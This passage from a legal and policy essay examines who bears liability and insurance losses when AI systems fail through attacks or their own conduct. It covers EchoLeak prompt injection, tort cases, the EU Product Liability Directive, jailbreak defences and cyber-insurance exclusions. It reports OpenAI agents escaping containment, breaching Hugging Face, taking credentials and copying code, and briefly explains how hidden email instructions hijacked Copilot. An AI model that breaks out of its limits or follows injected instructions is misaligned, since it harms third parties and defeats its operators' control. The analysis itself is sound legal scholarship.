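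These cases can't show how often agents break out. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies' silence did not mean they had none. By early September, Meta had also disclosed incidents, and Google's had become public. Some cases became public before the developer disclosed them. Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Bonta has spoken of 80 known incidents of "loss of control", but the Guardian's report of that figure, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, does not explain what they were.

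Ranking the companies by these disclosures would be a mistake. OpenAI published the longest account and has been sued partly over events it described. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. A compulsory rule would reduce that disadvantage, although there are too few cases to tell whether it would also have produced earlier reports. The cases are also a poor guide to attacks by outsiders. A developer whose own test goes wrong has the logs and knows that no stranger was involved, whereas the furniture workshop with the missing 4,000 euros has no such logs and cannot rule out a stranger.

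### EchoLeak and the software route

EchoLeak, by contrast, was a flaw that gave outside attackers a way in. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and documents. An outsider could send the worker an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question from the worker, it could follow the instructions and send confidential data to the outsider, without the worker clicking on anything. This is prompt injection in nearly the same form as the invoice in the payment case.

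Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw and told Microsoft privately in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak was thus a flaw with no known victim, whereas Hugging Face was breached in an attack that no person had ordered.

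The people who handled EchoLeak did not need to show an attacker or a loss, because it was enough that the researchers could make the product fail. In that respect the software route accommodates near misses better than most of the reporting laws do. It produced a repair and an identifier that other security teams can look up. It did not require Microsoft to explain why Copilot had treated a stranger's text as an instruction, or to show that the repair would also stop a differently worded email. The researchers published their own explanation of the method, but an identifier can be issued without one.

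The Hugging Face breach also led to repairs and at least one identifier, CVE-2026-66384, for a flaw that the agents had exploited in software inside OpenAI's network. An engineer who looks up that number can learn which product to update, but not why a group of agents had been searching it for weaknesses. That explanation is in OpenAI's technical report, which describes the impossible tasks, the messages between agents, and the company's plans to change training and monitoring. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it with hindsight, after the failure had been studied.

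How much the public learned about the causes depended on what OpenAI let outsiders examine. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The review therefore did not cover the warnings in May or the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

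## Who is liable when a third party triggers the failure

An outside review may explain why an AI system failed without settling who pays for the harm. A court has to decide that on the evidence it gets, often in the absence of the person most to blame. According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, American law students typically begin by doubting that a merely careless defendant should ever pay for someone else's crime. Most people would probably agree and tell the victim to pursue the criminal. Defendants can appeal to this intuition by arguing that nobody has a general duty to protect others from criminals, and that the crime, rather than their own carelessness, caused the harm.

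### How an American court deals with a crime

Suppose the pedestrian with the broken wrist sues the robot's manufacturer for negligence in an American court, and the manufacturer replies that a vandal put stickers on the sign. The judge first decides whether the manufacturer owed the pedestrian a duty of care. People usually do not have to anticipate crimes by others, but courts make exceptions. They do so most often when the defendant's own conduct exposed someone to a high risk or when the parties have a special relationship, such as innkeeper and guest. The manufacturer builds machines that move among people on foot, so the pedestrian has a good argument that it owed them a duty.

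The jury then considers whether the manufacturer was careless and whether its carelessness made a difference. The claim fails if a carefully designed robot would also have hit the pedestrian, whether or not a vandal was involved.

The crime becomes decisive at the next step, when the court asks whether it was a superseding cause, meaning an intervening act that broke the chain of causation. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of American case law. Under section 448, a third party's crime relieves a careless defendant of liability, even if the carelessness created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity might arise and that somebody might use it. Section 449 adds that the crime does not relieve the defendant if the likelihood of such an act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct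 careless.

If the manufacturer was careless because it never tested the robot on altered signs, section 449 applies, because people altering signs is the hazard that made it careless. If its only mistake was a battery that ran down too quickly, and a passer-by pushed the stranded robot into a cyclist, section 448 would give the manufacturer a much better defence, because few engineers would choose a battery with that risk in mind.

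The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction for negligence cases, requires a defendant using this defence to prove that a third party committed an intentional or criminal act, that the act came after the defendant's own conduct, and that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation. This attacker condition favours the defendant. The manufacturer doesn't have to name the vandal but must persuade the jury that there was one. If investigators find only rust and the remains of a poster, the defence fails because the manufacturer can't prove an intentional or criminal act.

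In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), a California appeals court held that this instruction was wrong for a claim about a product's design. Someone had thrown a piece of concrete at a truck, and the plaintiffs blamed the design of the windscreen. The court pointed out that the thrower had not chosen the truck because of a badly angled windscreen. A person who designs stickers to fool a robot does choose the target because of its weakness, so a manufacturer could argue that *Collins* does not help the pedestrian. But that argument again raises the question of whether the attack was foreseeable, and the published attacks on road signs make it hard to deny that it was.

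### Poisoned capsules, cockpit doors and hotel data

Diane Elsroth died in February 1986 after taking two Tylenol capsules from a box bought at a supermarket in Bronxville, New York. Somebody had put cyanide in the capsules and resealed the box so well that nobody noticed. The police never identified the killer. Her estate sued the supermarket and the manufacturer, McNeil, in a New York state court. The supermarket had the case moved to the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, where Judge Goettel dismissed every claim without a trial (*Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson*, 1988).

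The claim against the supermarket failed because the killer had almost certainly tampered with the box somewhere else and put it back on the shelf. The only precaution the judge could think of was to keep every vulnerable product behind the counter, and almost everything in a supermarket is vulnerable. It made no difference who the killer was, because the supermarket could not have prevented the harm.

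McNeil's packaging had three seals, and the FDA had acknowledged that no packaging could be completely tamper-proof. The estate claimed that better designs existed but offered no expert evidence of one. Its better argument was that capsules are easier to open and refill than solid tablets. The judge rejected that argument, holding that a drug manufacturer has no common-law duty to design products that frustrate criminal tampering and, in the alternative, that capsules sold in such packaging were not defective.

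The first ground is very broad and hard to reconcile with section 449, because the Chicago murders of 1982 had already shown that someone might poison capsules. The lack of evidence for a safer package is a more convincing reason for the result. An AI developer could still rely on *Elsroth* by comparing the FDA's statement about packaging with NIST's advice that some attacks on AI systems will succeed. A claimant would then need to propose a specific, affordable design, such as a hold on first payments to new accounts.

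The same court, the Southern District of New York, reached a different result in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003). Some of the injured and the families of people killed on two of the hijacked aircraft and at the Pentagon sued Boeing over cockpit doors that hijackers could force open. Boeing argued that it had no duty to prevent terrorists from using its aircraft as weapons, and that their crime broke the chain of causation. Judge Hellerstein let most of the claims proceed. He reasoned that Boeing could have foreseen the general danger without predicting the exact plot, because there had been many hijackings and an aircraft may well crash if intruders take over the cockpit.

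Boeing also argued that the terrorists were not the intended users of the doors. The judge replied that the intended users were the pilots and passengers who relied on the doors to stay closed. By Boeing's reasoning, no maker of doors or locks could ever be liable for a break-in. The same reply applies to a robot that reads signs. The vandal is not its user, but the delivery company and the people on the pavement rely on it to read real street signs, some of which have stickers on them.

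The judge distinguished two earlier cases in which courts had rejected claims against makers of ammonium nitrate fertiliser after terrorists used it in bombs. Fertiliser is useful and not itself a bomb, and its makers had no control over who bought it and mixed it with other ingredients. A developer whose chatbot gave instructions for making a weapon to a criminal might compare itself to those manufacturers. The comparison is weaker if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can refuse requests and close accounts than if it has released the model for anyone to download.

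Because this was a ruling on the pleadings, the judge assumed the families' allegations were true and did not decide whether the doors were defective. He dismissed the strict liability claims over the Pentagon crash because Virginia does not allow strict product liability. The litigation ended in 2017 without a jury deciding whether Boeing was liable. Foreseeability also has limits. Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7* describes a later ruling in which the same judge held that United Airlines owed no duty to those who sued over a third building, which collapsed after debris from one of the twin towers struck it.

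The hotel company Wyndham argued most directly that it was a victim. Hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company for unfair business practices. It alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers as readable text, failed to use firewalls, and let at least one hotel use "micros" as both its user name and its password.

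Wyndham replied that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business itself. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that Wyndham had given no reason or authority for this principle and that the judges could think of none. The court quoted section 449 and noted that Wyndham had not argued that the attacks were unforeseeable, an argument that would have been particularly implausible for the second and third attacks. The court also pointed out that the statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC can act before an attack does any damage.

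*Wyndham* helps the pedestrian less than it seems to, because a regulator brought the case under a consumer statute and the court again assumed the allegations were true. The company settled later in 2015 and agreed to run a security programme, but paid no fine. Still, the three cases are reasonably consistent. A cockpit door and a payment network are supposed to keep intruders out, and the plaintiffs could point to obvious improvements. Elsroth's estate could not, because McNeil had already done roughly what the regulator asked. A developer that follows published security advice will therefore be in a much better position than one that can prove only that there was an attacker.

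A defendant who loses the argument about superseding cause may still pay less because the attacker shares the fault. Many American states let juries divide fault among everyone responsible, and some include people who are not part of the lawsuit. Georgia's Supreme Court held in 2012 that a jury could assign part of the fault for an assault on a motel guest to the attackers. Suppose the pedestrian's damages are $20,000 and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the vandal and 30% on the manufacturer. If state law makes each party pay only its own share, the manufacturer pays $6,000 and the pedestrian has to collect the other $14,000 from the vandal, who may be unknown or unable to pay.

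### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law does not allow that reduction. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable to people injured by their defective products. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The manufacturer may try to recover money from the vandal afterwards, but the pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

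The 1985 directive already had a similar rule about third parties. The European Union has now added an example to the recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) that fits adversarial failures: a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. Recital 55 states that the manufacturer remains fully liable if the vulnerability made the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Carelessness by the injured person can still reduce the compensation, for example if they neglected to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

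The directive applies to products that manufacturers place on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive will continue to apply to robots supplied earlier. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026". Under that wording, neither directive covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

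The directive now expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It is broader in this respect than the Cyber Resilience Act. Information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is information, while a claimant would argue that the defect lies in the software that produced it. The courts will have to decide where the boundary lies.

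#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just by listing warnings. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn after its sale, and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Those requirements presumably include the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts, once that regulation applies.

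Article 13 matters only once the claimant has established a defect. The manufacturer will therefore argue that the robot was not defective, because the public cannot expect a small delivery robot to withstand a carefully designed attack, rather than that the vandal broke the chain of causation. If that argument succeeds, the manufacturer owes nothing. The attacker's skill can therefore still affect the result. An attack that fools the robot with ordinary stickers is good evidence of a defect, while one that uses a pattern specialists took months to compute is weaker evidence, unless the robot could have avoided the collision just by braking.

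Most of a manufacturer's other defences are less useful for software. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software under its control or in the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that can still update a robot's software therefore remains responsible for dangerous flaws that attackers discover later. A manufacturer that issues no updates may be liable for the resulting harm, even though the directive does not require anyone to issue them.

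A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence might succeed for a well-hidden backdoor in training data, but it would be much harder to use for an ordinary prompt injection, which security researchers have described in detail. Member states may keep, or in some cases introduce, laws that remove the defence.

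#### Who has to prove what

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

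Another presumption may matter most for AI systems. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Suppose experts put the probability of a defect at 60%, and a national court would normally require near certainty. The claimant would lose under the normal standard but could win under the presumption, unless the manufacturer rebutted it.

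None of these presumptions requires evidence about an attacker, which greatly helps a pedestrian who knows only that the robot drove on when it should have stopped.

#### Which losses the directive leaves out

Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. The directive does not cover property that the owner uses only for work, or data used even partly for professional purposes. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss (lost money without any injury or property damage), breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Victims can still claim for such losses under contract law or other national rules.

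### Blaming a user

A developer can also accuse the user of defeating its safeguards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging, among other things, that the product was defectively designed. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. It cited terms of use that require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

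The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. According to the complaint, the chatbot had told Adam that it could discuss the subject if the request was for fiction. If the family proves this, Adam's conduct will be hard to describe as an attack on the product. When OpenAI filed its answer, the case was heading for a jury trial and no court had ruled on the defence.

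Under California's standard jury instruction on product misuse, a manufacturer has a complete defence only if it proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the only cause of the harm. It is hardly extraordinary for a teenager to ignore the terms of use or say that a question is for a story. Less extreme misuse may still reduce the damages, so a developer has a reason to describe a conversation as a jailbreak even if it expects the complete defence to fail.

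OpenAI made a similar accusation against *The New York Times*. The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, attaching examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the *Times* had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said this person had made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. The *Times* replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying, by entering the opening words of its own articles.

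OpenAI's use of the word "hack" supported its argument about harm. If only an elaborate attack could produce the articles, ordinary readers were not using ChatGPT as a free substitute for a subscription, and the newspaper's losses were smaller. But even if OpenAI was right about the prompts, a user cannot extract an article from a model that has retained none of it.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims against OpenAI to proceed without deciding whether the *Times*'s prompts amounted to hacking. The *Times* and other publishers then asked for records of other people's conversations, partly to rebut the claim that they had manufactured their examples. In January 2026 the judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A developer that blames a failure on unusual prompts should therefore expect to have to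 produce evidence of how people ordinarily use its system.

No third party triggered the failure in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after the death of a grandmother, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

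Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline said it would comply with the decision, which does not bind other courts. If Air Canada had found malicious text on a web page that the chatbot read, it could have argued that it had taken reasonable care and that a stranger caused the error. Moffatt would have received the same wrong answer and lost the same money, but would have had to fight a longer and more expensive case over a few hundred dollars.

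### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

Many adversarial failures do not meet the legal definition of a crime, even when the defendant says "we were hacked". The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It also covers people who knowingly send a program, information or a command and thereby intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also requires intent and, for the offence of illegal access, the breach of a security measure.

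A person who puts stickers on a sign does not log in to the robot or bypass a password. A prosecutor could argue that the pattern sends information to the camera and impairs the robot's software, but the software still works as before and has only received a misleading picture. Charges of vandalism or endangering the public would be simpler because they don't depend on whether a road sign can transmit a command.

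Jailbreaks raise a different difficulty, because the user often has permission to use the service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who enters forbidden prompts into a chatbot probably breaks a contract without committing the offence of exceeding authorised access.

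Hidden text in an invoice is a better fit for the criminal law, since the writer wants to steal money and ordinary fraud offences may apply. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, also has an article on fraud committed by entering computer data with dishonest intent. But prosecutors must prove that intent to a criminal standard, and in other cases there may be none, as when someone puts a colourful sticker on a sign without knowing that a robot might read it.

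Autonomous agents can create the opposite problem, an apparent crime that no person committed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took credentials and copied private code. A person who did this would be an obvious candidate for prosecution, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it, and a court cannot convict a model. One offence in the American statute requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company intended the access, and carelessness in running a test is not enough.

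If lawmakers removed the requirement of intent, researchers and careless programmers could go to prison for accidents. Civil law is better suited to making a company pay for poor precautions. In its civil suit over the breach, California does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to attack anyone.

### What the pedestrian and the workshop can recover

In the robot case, an attacker's involvement affects liability more in an American court than under the new directive. The table is based on the assumption that the manufacturer placed the robot on the EU market after 8 December 2026.

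| Version | Pedestrian, American court | Pedestrian, EU directive | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacker | Manufacturer may avoid liability if the attack was unforeseeable, or pay only a share | Manufacturer pays in full if the robot was defective | Can sue the fraudster, who may have no money |
| Unknown attacker | Same defences, if the manufacturer proves that somebody tampered | Manufacturer pays in full if the robot was defective | Depends on its contracts |
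| No tampering found | No defence based on a crime | Manufacturer pays in full if the robot was defective | Depends on its contracts |

In every version, the pedestrian's best evidence is a test showing that the robot ignores a person in its path whenever it misreads a sign. That is evidence of a defect in Europe, and of carelessness or a defect in most American states. If the fault lies in vision software from another company, the pedestrian can claim the full amount from either manufacturer under the directive. A claim against the delivery company is less certain. The company did not make the robot, so the pedestrian would normally have to show under national law that the company was careless, for example because it kept using the crossing after several near misses.

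The pedestrian's European claim would be no weaker if an outsider had poisoned the training data, because the poisoned model would still be part of the product and Article 13 covers acts by third parties. To avoid liability, the manufacturer would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the backdoor.

The workshop cannot claim under the directive, because it lost only money, with no injury or property damage, and lost it in the course of business. If it is a company, it is also excluded because the directive compensates only natural persons. American tort law would probably not help much. New York's highest court, for example, refused to compensate businesses for purely financial losses when a building collapse closed part of Manhattan. The workshop will usually have to rely on its contract with the software company, which may exclude losses from fraud, wrong payments or both. An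 exclusion for fraud would leave the workshop with the loss because an attacker caused it. But if the company promised that the agent would pay only verified accounts, a payment to an unverified account would breach the contract whether or not an attacker was involved.

The supplier's position is closer to Moffatt's. It delivered goods and is still waiting for 4,000 euros. The workshop chose to let an AI agent handle its payments, so it can hardly tell the supplier to collect the money from the agent or from whoever wrote the hidden text. Unless the supplier was to blame for the altered invoice, the workshop will probably have to pay again.

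## Insurance, payment rules and compensation schemes

A workshop that has to pay its supplier twice can still ask its bank or an insurer to cover the 4,000 euros it lost, and either could pay long before a court ruled. But some schemes pay only after someone has established the cause of the loss. In the best-known dispute, the insurers argued that coverage depended on which government the attackers worked for.

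### Merck and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya reached the drug company Merck through a Ukrainian accounting program after attackers had taken over the program's update system. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its "all risks" property policies, which covered any physical loss they did not exclude and counted corrupted data as physical loss.

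Most of the insurers refused to pay. The policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, a military force or their agents, and the insurers' consultants had concluded that people working for Russia very likely organised the attack. Merck disputed this.

In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division ruled for Merck without deciding who the attackers were. It held that the war exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software, whether a government or a private person was behind it. The insurers had to prove that the exclusion applied, and courts interpret exclusions narrowly.

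Many insurers had already settled by then, leaving about $700 million in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, on the eve of a hearing in the state's supreme court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Cybersecurity Dive notes that the terms are secret. The dispute had lasted six and a half years, which a furniture workshop, unlike a company of Merck's size, probably could not survive.

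The same policies also covered losses while computers were out of action, but only if the failure was "the direct result of a malicious act directed at" the policyholder. A company relying on that clause had to show malice, but would lose its cover if the malicious act turned out to be an act of war. The court accepted that Merck's claim fell within the policies' cover, but another insurer might argue that software spread through a Ukrainian tax program was not directed at a company in New Jersey.

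### State-backed attacks at Lloyd's

Lloyd's is a London market in which groups of investors called syndicates write insurance. In August 2022, before the New Jersey appeal was decided, it told syndicates that cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 had to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. Policies also had to set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. If no government has attributed the attack, the insurer bears the burden of proof, according to Mallesons' *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for “state backed cyber-attack”*.

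Insurers then wrote many different clauses excluding state-backed cyber attacks. Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorted them into seven types for Lloyd's and announced which ones syndicates could keep using. The broadest permitted type excludes every state-backed attack. Another excludes all such attacks in wartime but, outside war, only those that significantly impair a state. A narrower version still covers losses outside the impaired state. Since July 2024, Lloyd's has barred syndicates from selling cyber insurance without such a clause or with one that falls short of the 2022 requirements.

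Under these clauses, a claim like Merck's would depend on facts that the New Jersey court did not have to decide. If Russia was responsible for NotPetya, and the attack significantly impaired Ukraine but was not part of a war, the broadest clause would exclude the whole loss. The narrower one would still cover the damage in New Jersey, but not the damage in Merck's Ukrainian office.

The choice of clause could matter even for the workshop. If the fraudster who hid text in the invoice worked for a foreign government, the broadest clause would exclude the 4,000-euro loss. The others would not, because such a small theft does not impair a state. Under the broadest clause, the workshop would be better off if nobody identified the fraudster, because the insurer then couldn't prove that a government was involved.

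### Terrorism insurance and the missing certificate

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies, which is good evidence that one very large attack can drive them out of a market. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing very large losses.

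Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), one or more individuals must have committed a violent or dangerous act to coerce the population or influence the government. The act must also have caused at least $5 million of losses of the kind that property and casualty insurance covers.

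Once certified losses for the year exceed $200 million across the industry, each insurer bears its own losses up to 20% of its premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $300 million in losses would therefore bear the first $200 million and receive $80 million towards the remaining $100 million. Payments stop when total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

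According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), no Treasury Secretary has certified an attack as an act of terrorism under the Act, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and the programme has never paid anything. Yet insurers collected an estimated $73.2 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025.

The programme has still achieved much of its purpose. Terrorism insurance is widely available again, and the Federal Insurance Office reports that insurers and their customers attribute this to the programme. The lack of certificates has also harmed victims less than one might expect, because insurers have to pay claims first and ask the government for its share afterwards. Insurers therefore mostly bear the risk created by uncertainty about the attacker. A business that declined terrorism cover is more exposed, because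 its ordinary policy may exclude an attack that is certified.

The test would work poorly for AI failures. The programme can cover cyber policies, but the Secretary needs to know enough about the attacker to judge motive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have met the definition, however much damage they did, because no individual committed the act to coerce anyone. The programme is due to expire at the end of 2027, and by October 2026 the House and the Senate had each passed a seven-year extension. The House version would raise the threshold from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029.

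### Unauthorised payments in the United States

American banking law has protected consumers from thieves since 1978 without requiring them to identify the thief. A customer who reports a lost or stolen bank card within two business days of noticing loses at most $50, and one who reports later loses at most $500. However, if the customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the bank statement showing it, they can lose whatever the thief takes after those 60 days. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money in the meantime. The bank has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer.

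A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. The bank has to establish whether that person had authority, which is usually much easier than identifying the thief. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or password to, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It also excludes transfers that a fraudster persuades the customer to make.

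### Britain's refunds for deceived customers

Britain has covered that second group since 7 October 2024. In an "authorised push payment" scam, a fraudster deceives someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder with new bank details. The victim's bank must refund them, and the bank that received the money must pay half the cost. The cap is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. It may refuse a customer who was grossly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable.

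The victim does not have to identify the fraudster but must have been defrauded. A dispute with an honest trader about poor work does not count as fraud, and neither does a mistake where the customer mistypes a digit.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks and other payment firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams, in the scheme's first 18 months. They closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, gives a refund rate of 65%, up from 54% before the scheme. The two figures are compatible because Frontier Economics also counted losses outside the scheme, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The cap makes little difference, since more than 99% of eligible claims fall below it.

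#### Whether banks tried harder

The value of these scams was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Making the receiving bank pay half seems to have been important. These banks hold the accounts that fraudsters use to collect money, but most previously had little financial reason to police them. The five payment firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%.

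This fits Lichtman and Posner's argument that whoever can reduce the damage should pay for it, but it is not proof, because the scheme applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Firms with unusually bad figures also tend to improve somewhat by chance.

Fraudsters may have switched to international payments, which the scheme does not cover. Losses from scams involving these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the scheme has a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, after deducting what the firms spent on prevention and administration. If all of the £39 million increase were displaced domestic fraud, it would exceed that benefit. But domestic fraud might have grown without the scheme, in which case the benefit is larger than estimated.

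#### Whether customers became careless

Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. This figure may understate carelessness, since banks told Frontier Economics that the standard is hard to enforce even against customers they consider careless. A January 2025 survey found that only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, so it is unlikely to have made the rest less careful. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports another survey in which refunded victims felt more vigilant, but people who have just been defrauded would probably feel that way even without a refund.

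Claims rejected because the customer had invented the fraud made up 0.5% of the total by value. A few payment firms suspected that more claims were invented but couldn't prove it. So far there is little evidence to support the fear that customers would be careless or dishonest, but this should be checked again once more people know about the scheme.

### Sabotage at a nuclear plant

Nuclear liability law goes further than either payment scheme, because it makes the plant's operator pay whether or not there was an attack. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, the operator is strictly liable for nuclear damage, even when sabotage caused it, and victims generally cannot sue anyone else. Since 2022 the minimum amount of liability for an ordinary reactor has been 700 million euros, and the operator must hold insurance or other financial security for it.

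The operator can recover the compensation it paid from a person who intended to cause the damage, so disputes over attribution happen later and do not delay payment to victims. The Product Liability Directive treats attackers similarly, but it requires the victim to establish a defect first.

Even nuclear law has an exception for armed conflict, hostilities, civil war and insurrection, so a drone strike on a reactor could lead to a dispute like Merck's, with much more at stake. The sabotage rule itself seems never to have been used after a major radiation release, so there is no record of how quickly victims would be paid. The rule would also be harder to apply to AI, because a nuclear plant has one licensed operator, whereas the purchasing agent has a developer, a deployer and probably another company that supplied the underlying model.

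### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Some insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI under general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures people or damages their property. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has published three exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

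These exclusions apply whatever caused the failure. If the policy of the robot's manufacturer contained one, the insurer could refuse to pay for the pedestrian's wrist injury whether stickers or rust caused the accident, provided that the robot's software counts as generative AI. An insurer could argue that it does, although most people would say that software for reading signs doesn't generate anything. Verisk's definition, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes systems able to "create content or responses", and the insurer could argue that a decision to drive on is a response.

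The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. If the software company's professional policy had such an exclusion and the company had little money of its own, the workshop could win its contract claim and still recover nothing.

In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers were using these exclusions. One lawyer told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though she thought some would prefer to charge more for the risk. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's wording, argued that without exclusions insurers "might just walk away". Insurers stopped covering terrorism after 2001, but nothing comparable has happened with AI.

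Insurers worry most about receiving many claims at once. If 10,000 businesses use the same purchasing agent and one hidden sentence manipulates it at all of them, losses of 4,000 euros each add up to 40 million euros. An insurer can set a sensible premium for 10,000 separate mistakes a year, because the total is fairly predictable, but not if all the customers may claim on the same day. A faulty model update could have the same effect without an attacker.

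### Policies written for AI

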